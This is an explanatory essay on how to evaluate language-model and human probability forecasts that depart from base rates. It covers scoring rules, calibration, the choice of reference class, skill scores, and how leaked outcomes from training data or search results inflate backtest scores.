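# Private knowledge or miscalibration: how to judge model forecasts that depart from base rates

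## What a departure from the base rate can mean

A probability forecast puts a number on how likely an event is. Both people and large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, make such forecasts. People usually judge a forecast by starting from the base rate, which is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Those similar cases are called the reference class. A forecast far from the base rate may rest on information that the base rate doesn't reflect, or it may be a mistake. Telling the two apart is an old problem, and most of the tools for it come from meteorology, statistics and psychology.

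Suppose that 20% of the bills that reach committee in an invented legislature become law. A model reads about one such bill and gives it a 70% chance. The departure is the model's probability minus the reference forecast, the number an evaluator compares it with, so here it is 50 percentage points. The reference forecast in this example is a base rate, but it can also be a statistical model's output or a price on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if the event happens. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used market prices this way. A bill also has more than one base rate, because it belongs to many classes (budget bills, opposition bills) with different rates. Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. For now, the example assumes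 that everyone agrees on 20%.

### Four explanations of the same number

The most favorable explanation is that the forecast reflects valid private knowledge, perhaps that the party leader sponsors the bill and a majority has already pledged its votes. Private knowledge here means anything bearing on the outcome that the forecast reflects and the reference forecast does not, including better reasoning from public newspapers. We can use Bayes's rule to calculate how strong that knowledge must be to justify moving from 20% to 70%. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the bill passes than if it fails. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so the ratio must be about 9.3. Pledges like these would have to be about nine times as common among bills that pass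 as among bills that fail, which would make them strong evidence, but not unusually so.

A departure can also mean that the model overreacted to weak evidence. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) added one sentence of context to short scenarios, for example that a company's founder had ten years of industry experience. In the two models they tested this way, a favourable sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. The scenarios have no real outcomes, so nobody can say how much movement was right, but one sentence can clearly move a forecast away from the base rate. Noise, meaning variation in forecasts that is unrelated to outcomes, has a similar effect. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) describes a forecaster who sees a real signal plus random error and reports the total at face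 value. These forecasts contain information but are too extreme, and pulling them towards the overall average corrects this. If the noise varies as much as the signal, the forecast should be half as far from the average as reported. By analogy, the right forecast for our bill might be about 45%, which is justifiably above the base rate but well below 70%.

A third possibility is that the model tends to give high answers in general, not just on this bill. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models, all now old, on 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Counting yes as 100% and no as 0%, the models' forecasts were on average 7 to 14 points higher than the outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama tested sixteen models without using outcomes, by asking each for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. In fourteen models the two answers added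 up to more than 100%, by 4 to 17 points on average, and in the other two they fell short by 5 to 8. They interpret this as optimism and pessimism, but the sum rises by the same amount whichever answer is too high, so a general tendency towards high or low answers is a safer interpretation. On these figures, such a tendency could account for part of a 50-point departure but not for most of it.

Finally, a departure can reflect leakage, which is access to the outcome, or to traces of it, that nobody could have had when the forecast was due. If the bill passed in March and the model's training text runs to June, the model may have based its 70% on text written after the bill passed. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model reading a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring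 that it would. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) name this kind of leakage as one of two broad reasons for caution about claims that language models forecast as well as people. Leakage may be common. Spiro flagged 27% of the 568 questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and nearly certain, though that rule will also catch some questions that were just easy.

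### Why one outcome settles so little

If the bill passes, the result favours the model by 3.5 to 1, because a pass had a probability of 0.7 if the model was right and 0.2 if the base rate was. If the bill fails, the result favours the base rate by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. An evaluator who initially considered the two numbers equally likely to be right would end up 78% confident in the model after a pass and 27% after a failure. This comparison tests only the two numbers, not why the model departed from the base rate. A pass is also consistent with a lucky overreaction or a tilt, and leakage fits it best.

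Suppose the model gives 70% to each of fifty bills whose outcomes are independent. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 35 bills should pass, give or take about 3. If the 20% base rate was right for every bill, about 10 should pass. That difference is too large to be due to chance. A result in between, say 20, suggests that the model found real evidence but gave it too much weight.

With a tilt, bills given a 30% or 40% chance also pass less often than forecast, and the average forecast over the whole class is too high. Leakage is harder to detect because leaked forecasts look excellent. More outcomes help detect it only if the evaluator also knows the dates and can check whether accuracy drops for events after the training text ends.

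This comparison is between forecasts and what happened, so it doesn't require knowing the "true" probability that a given bill would pass. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) emphasizes that the comparison works whether or not true probabilities exist.

### Scores, calibration and discrimination

When an evaluator scores a forecaster over many outcomes, counting how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not enough, because it can miss overconfidence. Yang and colleagues imagine an event with a 60% chance and two forecasters, one who states 60% and one who states 100%. Both forecasts are on the same side of 50%, so both forecasters are right equally often, although the second is badly overconfident.

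A scoring rule avoids this by attaching a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the standard definition: a rule is proper if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report makes it worse. Two strictly proper rules dominate the field. With p for the forecast probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and n for the number of questions, they are:

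Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/n) Σ [o · log p + (1 − o) · log(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both scores. Under the Brier score, our 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails; a 20% forecast would have scored 0.64 or 0.04, respectively. If the event's chance is q, the expected Brier score is lowest, at q(1 − q), when the forecast p equals q, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) sets out. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the forecaster who states 60% has an expected score of 0.24, and the one who states 100% has an expected score of 0.40. The logarithmic score is harsher at the extremes. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that it becomes infinite when a forecast of 0 or 1 proves wrong.

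A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the bills given a 70% chance should pass. Discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution, is how well the forecasts separate questions where the event is likely from questions where it isn't. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) observes that a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency may be perfectly calibrated and still useless to anyone who has to act on the forecasts.

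In real data too, a forecaster can be better calibrated without being more accurate. Across 1,367 events, Yang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and 0.069 for market prices. But the model's Brier score was 0.194 and the market's was 0.187, so the model was no more accurate than the market and possibly slightly less accurate.

### Right on average, far from the rate in each case

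A well-informed, calibrated forecaster's forecasts average to the base rate over a whole reference class, even though each forecast may be far from it. Most of what an evaluator does with base rates depends on this fact.

Calibrated forecasts average to the base rate. If we group the forecasts by their stated value, calibration means that the share of cases in each group where the event happens equals that value. The forecasts in a group therefore add up to the number of events in it, and all the forecasts together add up to the number of events in the class. Dividing both totals by the number of cases gives the average forecast and the base rate, which must be equal. In probability theory, a calibrated forecast is the expected outcome given some body of information, and the average of those expectations is the overall expectation. Every such expectation is also calibrated, according to *Combining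 Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017).

A calibrated model might give 20 of 100 bills a 70% chance of passing and the other 80 a 7.5% chance. Fourteen of the 20 would then pass, along with 6 of the 80, so the base rate and the average forecast would both be 20%. Yet every forecast would be more than 12 points from the base rate. The model's Brier score would be 0.0975, compared with 0.16 for forecasting 20% on every bill.

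So agreement with the base rate, case by case, is no test of accuracy. An evaluator who marked forecasts down for straying from 20% would rank the constant forecaster first and the better one below it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, already had this right. A forecaster with no skill at all does best by stating the climatological rate, the long-run frequency for the place and season, but one who can foresee departures from it should use that skill and will get credit for it. Brier's illustration was ten real forecasts in a period when it rained three times. Stating 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier's formula counts the error for rain and the error for no rain, so these figures are double what the modern one gives.)

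Averaging to the base rate doesn't prove that a forecaster is good. A model that gave 70% to the wrong twenty bills would also average 20%. Dawid treats the match as a minimal sanity check and points out that, where it rains on half of all days, someone who always answers 50% passes it, and so does someone who predicts every day correctly. We learn more when a model fails the check. If its forecasts average 35% and 20% of the bills pass, something is wrong with the forecasts. But the 20% has to be the rate among the bills in question. A historical rate may be out of date, and an evaluator who looks only at bills that made the news is using a different class.

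### What base-rate neglect is

Base-rate neglect is the error of giving the base rate too little weight when judging a particular case, though people often use the term loosely for any forecast that strays from the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested the narrower error in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group heard that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. By Bayes's rule, the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of 5.44, whatever the sketch contains, but the average answers were 50% and 55%. Without a sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. Given a deliberately uninformative sketch of a man called Dick, both groups gave a median answer of 50%, ignoring the base rate even though the sketch contained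 no evidence about his profession.

Kahneman and Tversky counted it as an error that people's answers barely changed when the base rate changed, not that the answers were far from the base rate. They held that the weight given to the base rate should depend on the expected accuracy of the evidence, so it can be right to give the base rate little weight when the evidence is good.

A forecast can be far from the base rate without neglecting it, as the cab problem shows. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses a version in which 15% of a city's cabs are green and the rest are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time reports that the cab in an accident was green. The probability that it was green is (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85), or 41%. The typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and leaves out the base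 rate. The correct answer is still 26 percentage points above the base rate, so someone who treated distance from the base rate as neglect would reject it in favour of 15%, which ignores the witness.

The same test works on the bill. If the base rate were 5% instead of 20% and the evidence still had a likelihood ratio of 9.3, the forecast should drop from 70% to about 33%, but a forecaster who neglects the base rate would stay near 70%.

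Researchers dispute how often people neglect base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy, that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that applying Bayes's theorem mechanically is a poor way to find errors when nobody has checked its assumptions. The last point matters for real forecasts because they don't come with a known likelihood ratio. There is less evidence about language models. *CogBias* (2026) cites work that found base-rate neglect in GPT-4, an early model, about as often as in people. Cho and Koshiyama found that every model they tested repeated the base rate correctly when the scenario stated it. This is only partly reassuring, because Kahneman and Tversky's subjects also got the rate right when they had no other information, and began to neglect it when they were given personality sketches.

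An evaluator facing the 70% forecast therefore first fixes the reference class and the reference forecast and rules out leakage. The evaluator then scores many forecasts, separates tilt and noise from information, and tests whether the model adds anything to the reference forecast. After that, the evaluator considers single departures and checks that need no outcomes, leaving the hardest case, a forecaster that knows more than its judges, for last.

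## Choosing the reference class and the reference forecast

So far the bill in the invented legislature has had one base rate, 20%, because everyone agreed to compare it with all bills that reach committee. Without that agreement, how far a forecast departs from the base rate depends on which reference class the evaluator chooses, so the evaluator has to choose the class before asking whether the departure is justified.

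### One case, many base rates

John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Venn's example was John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and the chance that he would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and consumptives die at different rates, and nothing about Smith determines which rate applies to him. An evaluator who reports a base rate of 20% should therefore state the class it describes, such as "bills that reached committee", and preferably the years it covers.

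Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is good advice, but it often fails to pick out a single class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a well-known example. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten attendees were former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we treat him as an attendee, 90% as a former scout and 67% as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule eliminates the 1%, but it can't choose between the other two, because neither group contains the other and there are no statistics on Canadian scouts.

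The numbers in this version of the example imply that Alfred paid, although philosophers use the example to show that the same evidence can support different conclusions. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. A forecaster who noticed this would put the chance that he paid at 100%, well above all three base rates, using only public facts.

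Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, or at least every version informative enough to guide reasoning. Some philosophers treat it as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but someone who thinks of probability as personal belief still has to decide which facts about the bill to take into account. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion, which removes the need to find the bill's one true probability. But Hájek concedes that anyone who has to act must still choose what to condition on. So an evaluator can't avoid the problem by calling the model's 70% a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

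The problem is less serious for someone judging many forecasts at once, which is Roth and Tolbert's main point. Two models, A and B, may both match the observed rate in every class anyone has checked, yet often disagree by more than 10 points. The cases where A's forecast is more than 10 points above B's are themselves a reference class. The observed rate in that class cannot match both models' average forecasts, so at least one model's average is off by 5 points or more. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score, and repeating the procedure brings the two models' forecasts closer together.

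Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases would take up to about 34,000 outcomes. Large disagreements need far fewer outcomes, and fifty bills were enough to tell 70% from 20%, but the method doesn't help with a single forecast. Model B can be as simple as a base rate, in which case the class to examine is the set of questions where the other model departs from that rate.

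### What a narrow class costs

Narrow classes fit the case better but contain fewer examples. Suppose our bill is a tax bill introduced in an election year, and 3 of the 10 earlier bills of that kind passed. The observed rate is 30%, but even if the true rate were 20%, three or more of ten bills would pass about a third of the time.

The usual solution is shrinkage, which means pulling the narrow class's rate towards the broad one by an amount that depends on how many cases the narrow class has:

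Combined rate = (k + m · b) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of passes among the n close cases, b is the broad rate, and m is the number of cases the broad rate counts for. If 3 of 10 close cases passed and we give the broad rate of 20% the weight of 20 cases, the combined rate is (3 + 4) / (10 + 20), or 23%. With 30 passes in 100 close cases, the same weight would give 28%, because the close cases would then count for five times as much as the broad rate.

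The weight should depend on how much the true rates differ across narrow classes. In the standard model, where those rates follow a beta distribution, the weight m equals b(1 − b)/s² − 1, where s is the standard deviation of the rates. A weight of 20 therefore amounts to assuming that rates for different kinds of bill typically lie about 9 points from 20%. If s were 20 points, the right weight would be 3, and our ten tax bills would give 28% instead of 23%. An evaluator who can't estimate s should at least try a few values.

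Too much shrinkage can make forecasts less accurate. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) predicted whether a language model's answer to a given question would name a given brand. A rate for each pair of brand and question, shrunk towards the brand's overall rate, had a Brier score of 0.060, against 0.113 for the brand's history alone, so the narrower class helped. But in 200 of the 216 pairs, the brand had appeared in all three earlier answers or in none, and not one of these pairs changed in the next round. About three quarters of the remaining error came from these pairs, because shrinkage kept the forecasts away from 0 and 1. In a later round, a rate with lighter smoothing scored 0.026, against 0.059 for the more heavily shrunk rate. It also used more and newer answers, so the lighter smoothing probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

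### How pooling creates skill and hides it

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of question, one that resolves yes 10% of the time and another that resolves yes 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows nothing about any question beyond its type, and forecasts the rate for that type, gets a Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting the pooled rate of 50% for every question scores 0.25. The forecaster's error is therefore 64% lower than that of the pooled rate, but no lower than that of the rate by type.

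Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that this happens in weather forecasting. They imagined a planet with two small islands where forecasters know only the local climate. They simulated 40,000 days, drew the forecasts at random from each island's climate, and scored them on whether the temperature would exceed zero. The forecasts had no skill, but three standard measures all indicated skill, and more of it the further apart the two climates were.

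Hamill and Juras then looked at real rain forecasts for the United States, covering 25 years of Januaries and Februaries. They used the equitable threat score, which compares correct warnings with misses and false alarms after allowing for hits expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 with all locations pooled. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped the locations into six classes by how often it rains there and averaged the classes' scores.

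Under the Brier score, the gain from quoting each type's rate instead of the pooled rate equals the variance of the rates across types. In the example with two types, each rate is 40 points from the average, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. This is the difference between the pooled rate's score of 0.25 and the separate rates' score of 0.09.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, in nine categories including weather, sports and cryptocurrency. Their reference forecast for every question was the overall yes-rate for the same period. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, this reference scored 0.216, while four older Claude models, given only the question, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a gain of about 0.03. By the formula, a forecaster who knew only the yes-rate for each type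 of question would gain as much if those rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, which seems quite possible across such a mixed set. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with a rate for each category, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from knowing about individual questions.

The comparison between categories has the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, but the better weather score could reflect a low base rate rather than more skill at forecasting weather. If about 15% of the weather questions resolved yes, someone who answered 15% every time would also have scored about 0.126.

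Pooling questions with different base rates can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which 50 questions have a 50% base rate and 50 concern rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125 overall. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the rest scores about 0.10 and looks better. Always forecasting 5% for the rare events already scores 0.0475 on those questions, so predicting them perfectly can't improve the total by much.

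Hamill and Juras found the same lopsided weighting in their simulations. One of their remedies is to calculate the proportional improvement for each class and then average the results. In the example from Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster who is perfect on rare events would get 50% (the average of 100% and 0%) and the other would get 20%, which reverses the ranking. The right ranking depends on what the forecasts are for. Hamill and Juras warn that the averages are unreliable when classes are small.

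### A ladder of references

Meteorologists use the word skill for accuracy relative to a reference forecast. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists the usual references as chance, persistence (assuming that current conditions continue) and climatology. Climatology is often a 30-year average, according to the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*. With Brier scores, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's score, so a perfect forecaster gets 100% and one that only matches the reference gets 0%.

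The table applies this to the calibrated model from the previous section, which gave 20 of 100 bills a 70% chance of passing and the rest 7.5%, for a Brier score of 0.0975. The table assumes that 25 of the bills are government bills, which pass 56% of the time, and that the other 75 pass 8% of the time. The scores for the statistical model and the market are invented.

| Reference forecast | Brier score of the reference | Skill of the model | What beating the reference shows |
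|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every bill | 0.250 | 61% | The model has some information, perhaps only that most bills fail |
| Pooled rate of 20% | 0.160 | 39% | The model separates likelier from less likely bills, perhaps only by type |
| Rate by type, 56% or 8% | 0.117 | 17% | The model can tell apart bills of the same type |
| Statistical model | 0.105 | 7% | The model has information outside the statistical model's variables, or uses them better |
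| Market price | 0.090 | −8% | The model has information or reasoning that the price did not reflect |

The model's forecasts are identical in every row. A developer could truthfully advertise 61% skill for a model that is worse than the market. A reference forecast of 50% is especially easy to beat, since someone who answers 20% for every bill already has 36% skill against it.

Every row applies only if the difference is too large to be chance and the reference was current. A statistical model is a good choice when a bill belongs to several overlapping classes, because it can estimate the effect of each feature and add up those effects even for combinations of features that have never occurred. That requires an assumption about how the effects combine, which should be tested on past cases.

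Market prices are the most demanding reference here, but only if people trade in the market and the evaluator takes the price from the moment the model made its forecast. A model that has seen the price can copy it, so matching the market may not be evidence of private knowledge. A model that fails to beat the market can still have private knowledge relative to the base rate. Our model plainly has some, since it beats both the pooled rate and the rate by type, but the traders have more. Results against real market prices come later, with the tests for added information.

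It also helps to know how much a forecast could improve on the reference. This is rarely clear for real events, but researchers can estimate it in a simulation. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast events in a strategy game, such as whether a city would fall. For yes/no events, the reference forecast was a base rate that the models also received. For the question of who would be ahead later, it was that the current leader would be. They estimated that even complete knowledge of the game's state and rules would improve the Brier score by only about 0.11 over these references, because the remaining error was due to chance. A gain of 0.03 would therefore be more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

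### Rates that came too late or went out of date

Evaluators often calculate the base rate from the questions they are scoring. No forecaster could have known that rate in advance, and it fits the outcomes better than any rate fixed beforehand. If the true rate is b and there are n questions, the expected Brier score of this hindsight rate is b(1 − b)(1 − 1/n). With ten questions and a true rate of 20%, this is 0.144. A forecaster who correctly said 20% every time would have an expected score of 0.16 and would seem to have negative skill.

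Li, Li and Cong used a hindsight rate, but with 1,500 questions the advantage this gives the reference forecast is negligible. The advantage grows as the evaluator divides the questions into narrower classes. If every question has its own class, the hindsight rate equals the outcome and scores a perfect 0. Hamill and Juras recommend taking the rate from a long independent record. Where none exists, they suggest cross-validation, here by calculating the rate for each question from the other questions.

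A historical rate avoids this problem but may be out of date. Forecasting p when the current rate is b adds (p − b)² to the expected Brier score. In the Polymarket data, the less common answer was correct for about 37% of the questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and about 31% of those from mid-2025 onwards. These percentages follow from the outcome variances that Li, Li and Cong report. Using the older rate for the later questions would have added only about 0.003 to the expected Brier score, assuming that the same answer was the less common one in both periods.

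The loss can be much larger. If an election raised the share of bills that pass from 20% to 40%, the old rate would lose 0.04. A model that answered 40% for every bill would then beat the historical rate, even if it could not distinguish one bill from another. It would have valid private knowledge, but only about the legislature as a whole. An evaluator can detect this by using both references, because a model that beats the historical rate but not the hindsight rate probably had little private knowledge beyond the change in conditions.

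### The outside view

The best-known argument for starting from a reference class is about planning. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. A planner who looks only at the project itself imagines it going well, because each possible problem is unlikely. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying a building, the chance of at least one delay is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking instead how long such projects usually take, which is now called the outside view. Planners have turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting, in which they find a class of similar finished projects, obtain the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

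Kahneman and Tversky suggested a five-step procedure in which an expert chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive forecast for the case, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and then moves the forecast towards the class average. The forecast should move further when the outcome is less predictable. They said that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

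They also saw that choosing a class involves a trade-off. A publisher predicting a novel's sales could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general. When no class seems comparable, they suggest predicting a different quantity. The costs of two very different development projects are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. Hamill and Juras make a similar proposal for weather. If forecasters predict whether the temperature will exceed the local median, instead of whether it will exceed zero, every location has the same base rate.

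*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt based on the outside view, which tells the model to consider the historical frequency of similar events before any details, and then adjust. But the model must decide which events are similar. If it starts from the 56% rate for government bills and the evaluator starts from 20%, most of a 50-point departure comes from their different reference classes. The evaluator can discover this by asking which class and rate the model used. The class the model states may not be the one that produced its forecast, but the evaluator can check it.

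The main objection to the outside view is that people can disagree about the reference class as easily as about the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this "reference class tennis". LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarizes the argument that the experiments supporting the outside view used new cases that closely resembled old ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. The invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture much less closely. Someone who thinks the internet is more like television will use a different class, and the discussion ends without agreement.

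This objection seems right for one-off events with few close precedents. Two people who disagree about how much the internet will change the world will probably choose reference classes that fit their views, and calling the result an outside view adds no evidence. The objection is weaker for forecasts about bills, because an evaluator can try both classes on past cases and see which rate would have scored better.

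Even with bills, the evaluator must choose the reference class before seeing the forecast. Otherwise, even an honest evaluator's opinion of the model can influence the choice. Given a forecast of 70%, someone who trusts the model will notice that the bill is a government bill and find a gap of only 14 points from the base rate, while someone who distrusts it will notice that it is an election-year tax bill and find a gap of 47 points.

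### Fixing the class in advance

The evaluator should write down the choice of reference class before anyone sees the forecasts. The record should say which cases count, which years they come from and who collected them, precisely enough that a second person would calculate the same rate. The rate should use only cases that had resolved by the time the forecast was due. The record should also state the shrinkage weight, or the smallest number of cases a class needs before its own rate replaces the broader one. If conditions have changed so much that the old rate seems useless, the evaluator should say so at this stage and name a substitute.

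Before scoring the model, the evaluator should score the reference forecasts the same way, as Hamill and Juras recommend. A forecaster who only quotes the local climate should show no skill, so a positive score would have exposed the problem on their two islands. Likewise, if quoting the rate for each type earns a positive score, the reference is too coarse.

No rule identifies the one correct class, so it is better to report several. For our bill, these might be 20% for all bills that reach committee, 23% for election-year tax bills after shrinkage, and 56% for government bills. Moving from 20% to 70% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9.3, and moving from 23% requires about 7.7. Starting from 56%, a ratio of 1.8 is enough, so a model with one modestly favourable fact about the bill could reasonably forecast 70%.

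## Making sure the model did not already have the answer

If the base rate is 20% and a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing, the bill's passage counts in the model's favour only if the model had not already read about it. It may have, because most forecasting tests of language models are backtests, in which the evaluator asks about events that have already happened and tells the model to answer as of an earlier date. Backtests produce hundreds of scores without months of waiting, but the model can learn the answers in several ways.

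### How much a few leaked answers are worth

A model forecasts whether each of 100 bills will pass, and 20 of them do. It has no information about the bills except the outcomes of ten chosen at random. It answers 100% for the two of those that passed, 0% for the eight that failed, and 20% for the other ninety. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.144, compared with 0.16 for the base rate. In general, a model that has the answers to a share f of the questions and gives the base rate for the rest has a skill of exactly f.

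The scores do not reveal the leak, because genuine private knowledge about ten bills would produce the same scores. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, average 20%, and separate some of the bills that pass from some that fail. The two largest departures, each 80 points above the base rate, are both correct.

Leaks about events that happened improve scores the most here. Knowing that a bill passed improves the score on that bill from 0.64 to 0, while knowing that it failed improves the score only from 0.04 to 0. Small leaks can also change rankings, because good forecasters' scores are close together. The calibrated model that scored 0.0975 against the market's 0.090 would match the market if it had the answers to about 8% of the questions.

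*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built from language models and news searches. The team tested several models in the system on questions from a prediction market. gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, got the best score, 0.108, slightly better than the market price's 0.111. But 17% of that model's searches had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions, so the team dismissed the result as a mirage.

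### Training data and its uncertain end date

A model may remember an outcome from its training text, and telling it to ignore what it remembers works poorly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters found the two sets almost equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. When the researchers told the models to use only what people knew before 2023, the gap between the models' two scores shrank by 48%. It shrank by 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage.

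The alternative is to ask only about events after the training data ends, but that date is often uncertain. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o on what date the US and Chinese presidents had met in 2023. The model, whose official cutoff was October 2023, said it knew of no meeting. When the researchers told it in the instructions that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. That may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Alur and colleagues give the cutoff of OpenAI's o3 as May 2024 in one part of their report and October 2023 in another.

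A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because most companies don't change a model after releasing it. But the standing instructions a company adds to its chatbot can still contain recent news. Paleka and colleagues suggest either adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff or using the release date.

Training a model to forecast creates another leak, because questions are related. If the training set reveals who won an election, the model has a strong hint about who won the earlier primaries. The evaluator should therefore train the model only on questions that resolved before the date of the first test forecast. Paleka and colleagues say that sorting the training questions by date is not enough to teach long-range forecasting, because the model learns each outcome just before it has to predict the next.

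### Search results that come from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, and in backtests they usually limit the search to pages published before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collecting about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's. A system that reads only ten pages would find fewer answers, but those pages would tend to be the most relevant ones.

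The leaks came about in several ways:

- A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- An article from 2016 was clean, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

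El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. They had picked questions for which such a page existed, so the result shows how much a leak can help but doesn't measure how much leaks inflate a typical backtest.

Search results can leak later information even after every page containing it has been removed, because today's search engine ranks the remaining pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which few people outside China had heard of then. The ranking reflects the pandemic even if every page is genuine.

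Alur and colleagues measured leakage in their own system. A language model flagged search results that seemed to reveal later events, and the researchers checked a sample of 502 results by hand. They found real leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged results and 9 of the 421 unflagged ones. From the flagging model's accuracy in this sample, they estimated that 1.65% of all 4,411 results were leaks.

That figure is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample but only 5% of all results, so the sample overstates how well the flagging model caught leaks. If 9 in 421 is the right leak rate for unflagged results, those results contained about 89 leaks, not the 26 the team estimated, and the overall leak rate was about 3%.

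The team blocked pages that often leaked answers, such as stock-price histories, weather records and chess players' Wikipedia entries. It then tested whether the remaining leaks mattered. Excluding everything that a model flagged as a leak raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and substituting a 50% forecast on questions with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Both changes are tiny, but neither check removes the leaks that the flagging model missed, which were about two thirds of the total on the corrected estimate.

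Even a low leak rate per result can affect many questions. If 1.65% of results leak, independently of one another, a forecaster that reads thirty results has a 39% chance of seeing at least one leak. Leaks tend to cluster, so the real chance should be lower. An audit in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) flagged at least one result for 14 of 76 questions, or 18%. Filtering helps but doesn't catch every leak. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 results that had passed the filter still leaked.

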